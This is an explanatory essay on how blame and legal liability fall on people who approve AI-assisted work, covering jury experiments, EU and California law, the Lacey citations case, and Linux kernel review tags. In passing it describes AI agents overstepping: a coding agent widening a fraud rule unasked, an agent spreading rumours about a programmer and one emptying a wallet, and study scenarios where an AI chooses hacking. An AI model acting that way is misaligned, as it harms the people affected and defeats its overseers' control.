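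People may also blame a driver who they know was in no state to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed mainly the driver, even though they accepted that the driver had become less aware of the situation and less able to intervene, in some cases only because the driver's mind had wandered. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies of cars that had no steering wheel, pedals or override switch, where people shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. Having an override seems to attract blame even when the person is badly placed to use it. A reject button could therefore make the engineer feel responsible for what she approves and make others blame her for it, however little time she had.

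People may assign credit differently from blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people rated an AI driving assistant as less responsible than the human driver when there was a crash, but about equally responsible when there was none.

### Overruling an AI system that was right

An approver is in a worse position if the AI system caught the problem and she dismissed its warning. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

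Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. That share fell slightly, to half, when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and rose much more, to nearly three-quarters, when the AI system had found the bleeding but the radiologist had not.

When the radiologist and the AI system had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how many of the AI system's all-clears were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Learning that even the AI system misses some cases may also suggest to participants that the case was hard.

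The order of work also mattered. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of bleeding. The mistake, the warning and the injury were the same in both versions of the case, but 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result in view, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

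Reading the scan twice may help a radiologist's legal defence more than it improves the diagnosis. In Pesapane's experiment, forming a view before seeing the AI's verdict did little to protect radiologists when that verdict was wrong. The experiment concerned AI errors, so it can't show how often a second reading would stop someone from dismissing a correct warning. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, points out that it is also unknown whether jurors would be as lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan twice if the AI system had missed the problem.

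Disagreeing with an AI system does not always count against a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 Americans about a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice on chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with American and German members of the public and with German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

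All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. The Americans rated rejecting it 4.7 out of 7 and accepting it 5.5. When the AI system recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI system and normal practice, and that combination looks worst. By analogy, the engineer would be most exposed to blame if she overruled an AI reviewer's recommendation to do something the bank's own rules required, such as a test on last month's payments.

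### When people blame the AI system more

Other experiments have found more blame for the machine, and differences in experimental design explain much of the conflict. One difference is whether the human and the machine act separately or together. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports a study of 198 people in which each crash involved a single driver, either human or automated, and the automated driver received more blame for its mistakes. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes another experiment in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and blamed the designers as well. With no human driver in the car, nobody nearby could share the blame. But results for single drivers vary. In one of Awad and colleagues' studies, people gave almost identical ratings to a lone machine and a lone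 human that failed to avoid a pedestrian.

The cause of the harm may also be clearer in some scenarios than in others. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants knew exactly who had decided what. In the scenarios, an AI system hacked into bank accounts and took money, and the researchers varied how much of this had been the user's idea.

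| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI system to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. In the loan scenarios nobody knew who had made the error, so participants had to rely on assumptions about who was free to act. This suggests that details in an incident report could change who gets blamed. The sentence "The team released a faulty rule" could lead readers to assume that the engineer was in charge. They might judge her less harshly if they learned that the agent had widened the rule without being asked.

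Mentioning people further from the failure may also help. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI system's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause, while their view of the AI system did not change. Readers might likewise shift some responsibility from the engineer to the manager who set her workload, but only if the report mentions the manager.

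Even people who blame the AI system may end up blaming a human. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors stories about harm from generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

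In somewhere between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI system, blame "leaked" to the user or the victim, so the company did not take on all of the AI system's share. The range is wide because the result depends on how the leak is calculated. A bank's incident review has a similar problem, since it can't discipline an AI reviewer either. If its members first blame the AI reviewer and then need a person to answer for the failure, they could settle on the reviewer's owner or the engineer who relied on it.

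### Feeling responsible and being held responsible

People may also judge themselves more gently than observers would. In the fourth loan study, which tested this, participants with an AI partner assigned themselves 56% of the responsibility but assigned 64% to Jo, an employee in the same position. The gap was about as large when the partner was human, so the AI system did not cause it. Having an AI partner raised both figures by similar amounts.

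That result suggests that working with AI doesn't always make people feel less responsible. People felt less responsible in the drone experiment when the AI system left them nothing to choose, but more responsible in the loan studies when an AI system replaced a colleague who could have shared the blame. An engineer might therefore feel more responsible working with an AI reviewer whose conclusions she can really reject than with a human partner, but less responsible if she clicks "approve" on a queue of changes that the AI reviewer has already passed.

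The second engineer may therefore feel less responsible when she signs, but find that others hold her more responsible when the change fails. She would then have less motivation to check, even though she would have more to lose from not checking. But this is an inference from separate experiments on different people and tasks. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility after the crash, and the loan studies measured it after an imagined audit, so neither captured how responsible people feel when they approve something. The circuit-board experiment also suggested that how responsible people feel is an unreliable guide to how well they check.

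None of these studies followed real approvers from sign-off to blame. A company could do this by asking its engineers, as they approve each of a random sample of changes, how responsible they feel for the result. If one of those changes later failed, the company could compare the engineer's answer with the share of the blame the engineer received in the incident review. Serious failures are rare, so the study would need many sign-offs or records from several companies.

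## How the law assigns responsibility to approvers

Courts and regulators have to decide who is legally responsible for a failure, usually without knowing how responsible the approvers felt. Lawmakers can require companies to provide competent overseers, or stop defendants from blaming the machine. Judges can disregard a human approval that changed nothing, or hold signers to a duty they cannot delegate. Which of these approaches they use affects whether the company, the AI system's maker or the approver is held responsible.

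### The duty to provide an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. It splits this work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

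Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak protection, because in Skitka's cockpit experiments, teaching people about the bias did not help them notice what the automated aid had missed.

Human oversight requirements are hard to enforce. An inspector can read a company's training slides but can't easily tell whether a reviewer is relying too much on the system at a given moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to these requirements. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

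According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. The Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs, but Gaube and colleagues list time and resources among the organisational factors that affect oversight. Seven minutes for a twenty-minute job is not adequate support. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart does not show whether the person assigned to oversight is able to do it.

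The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks a person out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks are important because pairs in the simulated rail task were more accurate when they checked independently. The rule still diffuses responsibility in the formal sense, because either person could have stopped a wrongful action. It also has a large exception for police, border and asylum authorities, who can do without the second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in their work can deprive someone of their liberty.

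None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them through changes that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| High-risk AI system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
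| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed |

Even then, the bank's engineer would probably not benefit. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not mention code review. The Act would therefore require an EU bank to train and support a loan officer who oversees its credit-scoring system, but not an engineer who approves its fraud rules.

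### Why the company pays the fine but the employee may lose her job

The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", as quoted by the German technology association VDE. A loan officer uses the credit-scoring system under the bank's authority, so the bank is the deployer. The Act penalises infringements by "operators", who include providers, deployers and some other businesses in the supply chain, but not an employee who oversees a system for her employer. It is sensible to place the duty on the bank, because the bank decides which loan officers to hire, how to train them and how many cases to give them.

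But the Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and Article 26 does not restrict how an employer may discipline an overseer who misses something. A regulator could fine the bank for training its loan officer badly, and the bank could still dismiss her for poor oversight of the system. She might challenge the dismissal under national employment law, and the regulator's findings would help her, but she would have to bring the case herself.

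Management advice can make this more likely. According to SmarterArticles, a September 2026 article by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group advises companies to name an accountable human for every decision because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. Under the AI Act, regulators can already hold the company responsible. Naming the loan officer does not move the company's legal duty to her, but it makes it easier for the company to blame her.

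### When the human decision hardly counts

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, and usually have to let the person contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A company might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends.

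The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline and kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

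The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have to. The ruling therefore puts duties on the company that produces the score, even when an employee at another company formally makes the decision.

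The court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. Lenders could estimate their reliance with Douer and Meyer's measure, but scores and decisions might also agree closely because the scores were usually right. In 2018, EU data protection authorities issued guidance with a more practical test. A company cannot fabricate human involvement, and the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

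An Amsterdam appeal court had applied similar reasoning in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. UK legislation passed the same year defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

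These rulings could help customers whose accounts were frozen by an EU bank. The engineer approved the fraud rule, but nobody reviewed any individual customer's case before the software froze the account. Her sign-off would therefore be weak evidence that a human took part in those decisions. The bank would have to justify the freezes under the rules for automated decisions, or show that those rules did not apply.

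### What a lawyer's signature promises

Some professionals can delegate work but remain responsible for checking it. In US federal courts, a lawyer has to sign each brief. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. In 1989, the Supreme Court called this the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility" and ruled that judges could punish only the signer under the rule, not the firm. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances.

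*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case before the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in 2025, tested these duties in a chain where AI had produced the first draft. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle a dispute over which documents the insurer had to disclose. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff.

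A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline for a ten-page brief and sent it to K&L Gates without saying where it came from. The K&L Gates lawyers put the material into the brief without asking about its source. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two referred to cases that did not exist.

Wilner could not find two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day, K&L Gates sent a revised brief without those two, but with about half a dozen other AI-generated errors. An associate thanked him for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI. Wilner learned about the AI tools only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

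Wilner found fault with both firms. The first had put colleagues "in harm's way" by hiding the outline's origin, and the second had failed to check it. He concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", which let him use the court's general power to punish abuse as well as the written rules. He suggested that the worst failure was sending the revised brief, because by then the lawyers knew something was wrong. Mock jurors reacted similarly to radiologists who dismissed a correct AI warning.

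| Who | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The two law firms | $31,100 in total: about $26,100 for the special master's fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs |
| The plaintiff | Lost the request for documents, but did not have to pay the award |
| The individual lawyers | No fine or disciplinary sanction |

The firms were "jointly and severally" liable, so the insurer could collect the whole sum from either one. Wilner did not decide how much each was at fault. He spared the individual lawyers because they had admitted their mistakes fully and sincerely, and because he saw the affair as "a collective debacle". He also declined to name most of them, but the order names the lawyer who used the AI tools. Wilner said the plaintiff was clearly not at fault, but she lost the chance to get the documents through this request.

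Wilner was the last check in the chain. He wrote that the false citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had nearly put them in a judicial order. He caught them by looking up the cases, which any of the lawyers could have done.

The signature rule is fair here because a citation takes minutes to check, and a lawyer who has not had time can refuse to file. Rule 11 also requires only an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances". The same duty would be much harsher on the bank's engineer, who could not test the fraud rule in seven minutes. A non-delegable duty can stop people from relying blindly on each other, but it doesn't give them the means to check.

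### California bars one excuse

When an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. A California law, AB 316, has barred this kind of defence since 1 January 2026. The Assembly gave it final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded opposition from the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce.

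California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused it autonomously. An analysis for the California Legislature connects this rule to the doctrine of intervening causation, under which an independent event can break the causal chain between a defendant's act and the harm. Without the new law, a defendant might have presented the AI system's own choice as such an event.

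The law does not make anyone automatically liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so Matthias's problem of unpredictable machines remains. They can also present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity".

That last defence lets defendants blame the human who approved the AI's work. Suppose the customers with frozen accounts sued the company that made the bank's coding agent. The company could not argue that the agent acted alone, but it could argue that the bank's engineer had read and approved the change. The ban on arguing that the AI acted alone also applies to people who "used" the AI, which could include the engineer if a customer sued her.

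Defendants will sometimes be right to blame the approver, who may have been careless. But a court should hear how much time the approver had and what she could see. Otherwise, the law may encourage companies to add human sign-offs mainly as a defence.

EU product liability law deals with this differently. A new directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective AI system and a radiologist both contribute to a patient's injury, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may seek a contribution from the radiologist or hospital, but the patient does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would probably not help the bank's customers.

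The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, also argue that an AI system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they note that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind it, without making the agent a legal person. They suggest considering how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its makers encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was used. These factors could help establish that somebody is responsible, but where several companies and users are involved, they may still dispute which of them it is.

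### Dogs, foxes and wolves

The Californian rule works only if there is somebody to sue. In *Charter of the AI Forest*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Seán Boddy and fellow Harvard researchers look to old English animal law for ways to deal with AI agents that have no obvious owner. In the abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they warn of a liability gap when the person or company behind an agent is hidden or does not exist.

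In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock described sorting agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. A domesticated agent is under the control of someone who can answer for it.

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | "Pomeranian": an airline's chatbot offers a discount by mistake | "Fox": an agent spreads rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
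| More dangerous | "Pit bull": a military AI system | "Wolf": an agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that medieval England regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to eliminate wolves. The Charter of the Forest, issued in 1217, required people in royal forests to have claws cut from their dogs' forefeet so that the dogs could not chase deer. Weinstock suggests restrictions with a similar purpose for AI agents. A bank's website could turn away agents that do not identify an owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also raises the possibility of a kind of incorporation for AI agents, so that people could sue them.

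Weinstock expects some wolves to come from long chains of delegation, in which thousands of agents report to one another and nobody can trace the result back to a person. Others could be agents that somebody started and forgot, which he compares to stray dogs.

The comparison with animals is older than the Harvard proposal. Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, argued for applying dog-liability rules to AI because businesses could then foresee their liability and courts would have precedents to follow. The title refers to the traditional "one-bite rule", under which owners are liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their dog was dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting England's Animals Act 1971, with the user as the agent's "keeper". It also notes that if an agent misbehaves randomly and rarely, its user may have no way of knowing that it is dangerous,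 so a rule based on knowledge could leave the first victims without compensation.

Such a rule would make records of earlier failures important. If the bank had logged every fault its release gate missed, it could hardly claim not to know the gate was unreliable. The rule might therefore give the bank a reason not to keep a log, unless the law also required one.

The animal comparison is less useful inside the bank, where everyone knows who owns the coding agent. The bank would have to compensate its customers, much as a dog's owner would, but the comparison doesn't settle how the bank should divide the blame among its own staff.

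### Splitting the bill with the reviewer

Neither *Lacey* nor the text of California's new law settles how a court should divide liability between the company that deploys an AI agent and the person who reviews its work. In *Lacey*, the two firms shared one debt. The California law lets defendants raise other people's fault, but contains no formula for weighing an approver's missed error against a company's decision to give her too little time.

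Fault may be hard to assign in such cases. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts an AI-drafted email, where it is easy to see what the user asked for and accepted, with agents that produce long, branching and partly hidden chains of causes. An approver may see only the last link. Her share of the fault should then depend on what she could see there, and the company should have to account for the rest.

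The division of fault matters most when the reviewer is not an employee. A hospital may use a self-employed radiologist, and a court could make her or her insurer pay for her share of a missed cancer. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, so if a jury put 30% of the fault on the bank's engineer and 70% on the bank, the bank would normally have to pay both shares.

Criminal law does not divide responsibility this way. Prosecutors can charge the person closest to the harm and nobody else, as they did after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona.

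Civil law often protects employees from having to pay damages, but not from losing their jobs. In California, an employer must generally cover losses that an employee incurs while doing the job, but it can usually dismiss the employee without giving a reason. If the bank were in California, the engineer would be unlikely to have to pay the customers herself, but the bank could compensate them and still dismiss her.

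## Giving each approver a defined and accountable scope

The engineer's share of the fault is hard to settle partly because nobody at the bank decided what her approval meant. She may have meant only that the code did what its description said, while her manager took it to mean that the rule was safe for customers. The bank could have prevented this confusion by defining a scope of approval for every sign-off, stating what the approver is confirming and what the approval doesn't cover.

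### What a sign-off should state

A full record would also include the evidence the approver saw, whether she could block the work and how much time she had. The engineer's record might read: "Does the code do what its description says? I read the code and the automated test results. I could block the change and had seven minutes. I did not check how many payments the rule would match."

The last sentence helps the customers most, because the bank learns from it that somebody else has to check the payments. The rest protects the engineer. What she saw is relevant to the knowledge condition for responsibility, and her time and power to block are relevant to the control condition. If the bank had asked her to certify in seven minutes, without any payment data, that the rule was safe for customers, anyone reading the record could have seen before she signed that she didn't have the time or data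 to judge that.

An AI check also needs a defined scope and a human owner. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they watch how a system performs over time and redesign or retrain it if necessary. The owner of an AI check provides systemic oversight.

Even carefully defined scopes leave things out, so one person has to be accountable for whatever they miss. The best choice is whoever designs the chain and sets the workloads, since that person can add a missing check or give an approver more time.

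### Four tags in the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long used narrow sign-offs. A proposed change, or patch, may pass through several maintainers, each responsible for part of the kernel, before it reaches Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. People record their part in this with tags, one-line statements that carry their names. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines each tag.

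| Tag | What the person states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They wrote the patch or have the right to pass it on under its licence | Whether the code works |
| Reviewed-by | They did a technical review, raised their concerns and know of no remaining reason to keep the patch out | Any guarantee that it will work in a given situation |
| Acked-by | They accept the patch | Often, every part that doesn't affect their own code |
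| Tested-by | They tested it successfully in some environment | Other environments |

The rules also cover when a signer may rely on others' work. A maintainer who passes on an unmodified patch can rely on the previous person's certificate of where it came from. If the patch changes substantially, earlier reviews and tests may no longer apply, and the author should then remove the review and test tags. At the bank, an engineer's approval would likewise lapse if an AI agent rewrote the rule after she had read it.

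A reviewer's statement that there are no known issues also covers problems outside the reviewer's specialism, so a reviewer who spots a serious one can't honestly give the tag and keep quiet. The bank's scopes need a similar rule. Without one, the engineer could notice that a fraud rule looked far too broad and let it through because payments were outside her scope.

In the Linux kernel project, if someone had the chance to comment on a patch and did not, the patch's author can list them under a "Cc" tag, which records only that they received it. People can also qualify their consent with a suffix to the Acked-by tag, which the project introduced in January 2025, according to the change log of the kernel documentation. For example, someone can explain that they accept a patch as a user of the feature and not as a reviewer of the code.

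### Whether an AI reviewer can sign

In May 2026, an AI reviewer called Sashiko gave a patch a Reviewed-by tag. The maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected furiously, arguing in *Stop false review statements* (2026) that a tool cannot state an opinion and so cannot make the reviewer's statement. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, replied that there was no such rule. Roeck had seen Sashiko find real bugs in patches that people had already reviewed, and trusted its feedback significantly more than human reviews.

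They also disagreed about its accuracy. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80–90% of its findings were false alarms, while Roeck estimated that roughly 80–90% were correct. Both figures were impressions, possibly of different parts of the kernel. But better figures would not have settled the dispute, because Kozlowski's main objection would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake.

A third developer, Laurent Pinchart, pointed out that the project also accepts reviews from beginners who miss things. But beginners learn from the responses they get, and Pinchart did not think the AI reviewer would learn from its exchanges with developers. Jani Nikula, a developer at Intel, said that a maintainer can check a bug that an AI reviewer reports, but can't tell how rigorous the review was if the AI only replies that the patch looks good. The quality of the review also depends on which model is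 running that day and how much computing it uses.

Kozlowski (2026) proposed rewording the documentation to make clear that a reviewer is a person, and by July the project had adopted the change. Sashiko continued to comment. Brown (2026) quotes the developer Vlastimil Babka, who noted in the discussion of an earlier draft that the kernel's automated test systems don't get a Tested-by tag for every patch in which they find no bugs. The project therefore uses the warnings of its automated checkers but doesn't count the absence of a warning as approval, and the same rule would be sensible for the bank's AI reviewer.

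The kernel's rule for AI-written code is similar. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by tag, because only humans can legally certify where a patch came from. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". That responsibility is much broader than the certificate, which covers only origin and licensing. It is reasonable for someone who chose to use an AI agent and can wait to submit the code until they understand it, but it would be less reasonable for an approver who has to clear a queue of other people's work.

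An AI assistant that fixes kernel bugs must also say when it could not build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on untested ones. The bank could require the same of its coding agent, whose change would then come with a note that nobody had run the rule on past payments.

For much of 2026, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag if they had used AI, but this label did not work. Only about 10% of the patches for version 7.3 carried it (Linux Stans, *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, 2026), although one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Hildenbrand (2026), another maintainer, complained that the tag did not show how people had used AI. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested that it also state the kind of help, such as design or tests, which would have made it more like a scope. In October,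 the project's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag.

The rule failed largely because few people acted on it. Some contributors had never read it, others feared criticism for using AI, and few maintainers asked. The bank's scopes would probably fail too if they were just another form to fill in. They would be harder to ignore if the release gate blocked any change that left a required question unanswered.

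### Certifying a batch of medicine

The EU's rules for medicines put more weight on a single signature. Before a company can release a batch of a medicine for sale, it must be certified by a Qualified Person, a specialist whose education and experience meet legal requirements. Under Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which took its current form in 2016, the Qualified Person is responsible for whether that batch was made and checked according to the law, the medicine's authorisation and good manufacturing practice. The company that holds the authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. If a correctly made batch harms patients because of an unknown side effect, the Qualified Person's certificate was still accurate.

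Annex 16 lists about twenty matters that the Qualified Person must ensure are in order. Nobody could personally watch every step, so it allows trained staff or outside companies to do the work. The Qualified Person can rely on the manufacturer's quality system but needs continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. An engineer working under a similar rule could rely on the AI reviewer for the faults it is known to catch, as long as the bank kept measuring how many it missed and showed her the results.

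Manufacturing often takes place at several sites. A Qualified Person at one site can confirm in writing that a stage met the requirements, and takes responsibility for that stage by doing so. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch can either take responsibility for the whole batch or share it with those who confirmed the earlier stages. Each must have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, so signing for a stage without that knowledge breaks the rules even if the batch is fine.

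Annex 16 also limits the signer's discretion. If something unexpected happens during manufacturing, the Qualified Person may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and the problem has been investigated. The bank could similarly let an approver pass a rule that slightly exceeded the limit on frozen payments, as long as she recorded why, but not let anyone waive the test itself.

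### A senior manager for every part of the bank

After the financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager at a UK bank has a statement of responsibilities that describes the parts of the business they manage. To prevent gaps between these scopes, the bank also has to keep a map of the responsibilities and make sure that a senior manager has overall responsibility for every activity.

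If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Senior managers can delegate work, but they must choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively.

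A computer failure at the British bank TSB shows how much oversight that can require. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system run by a supplier, and many customers lost access to their money. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly, and had relied on the supplier's written assurance that it was ready without finding out enough about the basis for it. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

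This is roughly the opposite of a moral crumple zone. The regulator pursued someone with authority over the project and judged him by how he had managed it. If the bank with the frozen accounts were British, its regulators could ask the senior manager responsible for fraud controls how the bank tested new rules and how much time reviewers had. The regime would not fully protect the engineer, because basic conduct rules apply to ordinary staff too, and the bank could still discipline her.

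### The fraud rule again

The bank could borrow from all of these. In the version below, a fraud analyst rather than the engineer now judges the rule's effect on customers.

| Check, and who answers for it | Question | Evidence and time | Power | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent's change: the developer | Is this the rule the fraud staff asked for? | The request and the code; no time limit | Can withdraw it | The number of customers affected |
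| AI reviewer: head of developer tools | Does the code contain common faults? | The code; under a minute | Comments only | Whether the rule is a good idea |
| Engineer | Does the code do what its description says? | The code and its tests; 7 minutes | Can block | The number of payments matched |
| Fraud analyst | Would the rule stop too many ordinary payments? | A trial on last month's payments; 13 minutes | Can block | Code quality and unusual months |
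| AI release gate: head of releases | Are all the answers present, and is this the version people approved? | The approval record; automatic | Can block | Whether the answers are right |
| The whole chain: head of fraud systems | Do these questions cover what could go wrong, and do people have time to answer them? | Missed faults and workloads, every month | Can stop releases or change the chain | Individual changes |

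In the original story, the bank had not asked anyone to test the rule on past payments. That check fell outside both the engineer's scope and the release gate's, so whoever designed the chain would be mainly accountable for the frozen accounts. The engineer would be accountable for checking that the code matched its description, and if it did, her approval was correct.

In the new chain, the analyst would see the trial's result. If the trial showed thousands of ordinary payments and she approved the rule anyway, she would have to explain why, and would probably deserve blame. If the head of fraud systems had told her to skip the trial in a busy week, that person would answer for the consequences. If the trial looked fine but customers' payments changed over the holidays, perhaps nobody would be to blame, though the head of fraud systems would still have to explain why one month of data had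 seemed enough.

If the agent described a narrow rule but the code contained a broad one, the engineer should have caught the mismatch and the analyst's trial should have revealed it, so both would have to explain why they missed it. Either could have blocked the rule, so the chain still diffuses responsibility in the formal sense. But the scopes change which feature of the failure each person answers for. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation, and the bank has chosen it deliberately.

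The table also shows how long a proper check takes. The engineer has time for her part, but the fraud staff would need thirteen minutes for each of the 68 weekly changes, or nearly fifteen hours a week. Defining each approver's scope does not create that time, but it shows the head of fraud systems that nobody was previously doing the fifteen hours of checking that the approvals implied. Software could run the trials, which would leave the analyst to decide how many frozen customers are too many.

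### Testing whether the sign-offs are real

Giving an approver a clear scope does not prove that she answered the question it sets. One check is to have approvers record their own judgement before they see the AI system's. This did little to stop radiologists from changing their minds when the AI was wrong. The bank could still use the records to count the known faults that the engineer and the AI reviewer both missed, as Sossavi and colleagues did for cancers, and so estimate how much protection the engineer adds.

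With this method, the bank never learns about faults that everyone missed unless they cause trouble later. Planted faults avoid this problem because whoever planted them knows where they are. Airport security systems do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The bank would learn the most from planted faults that the AI reviewer did not comment on, since people tend to miss those. It would also need to ensure that the planted faults could not go live.

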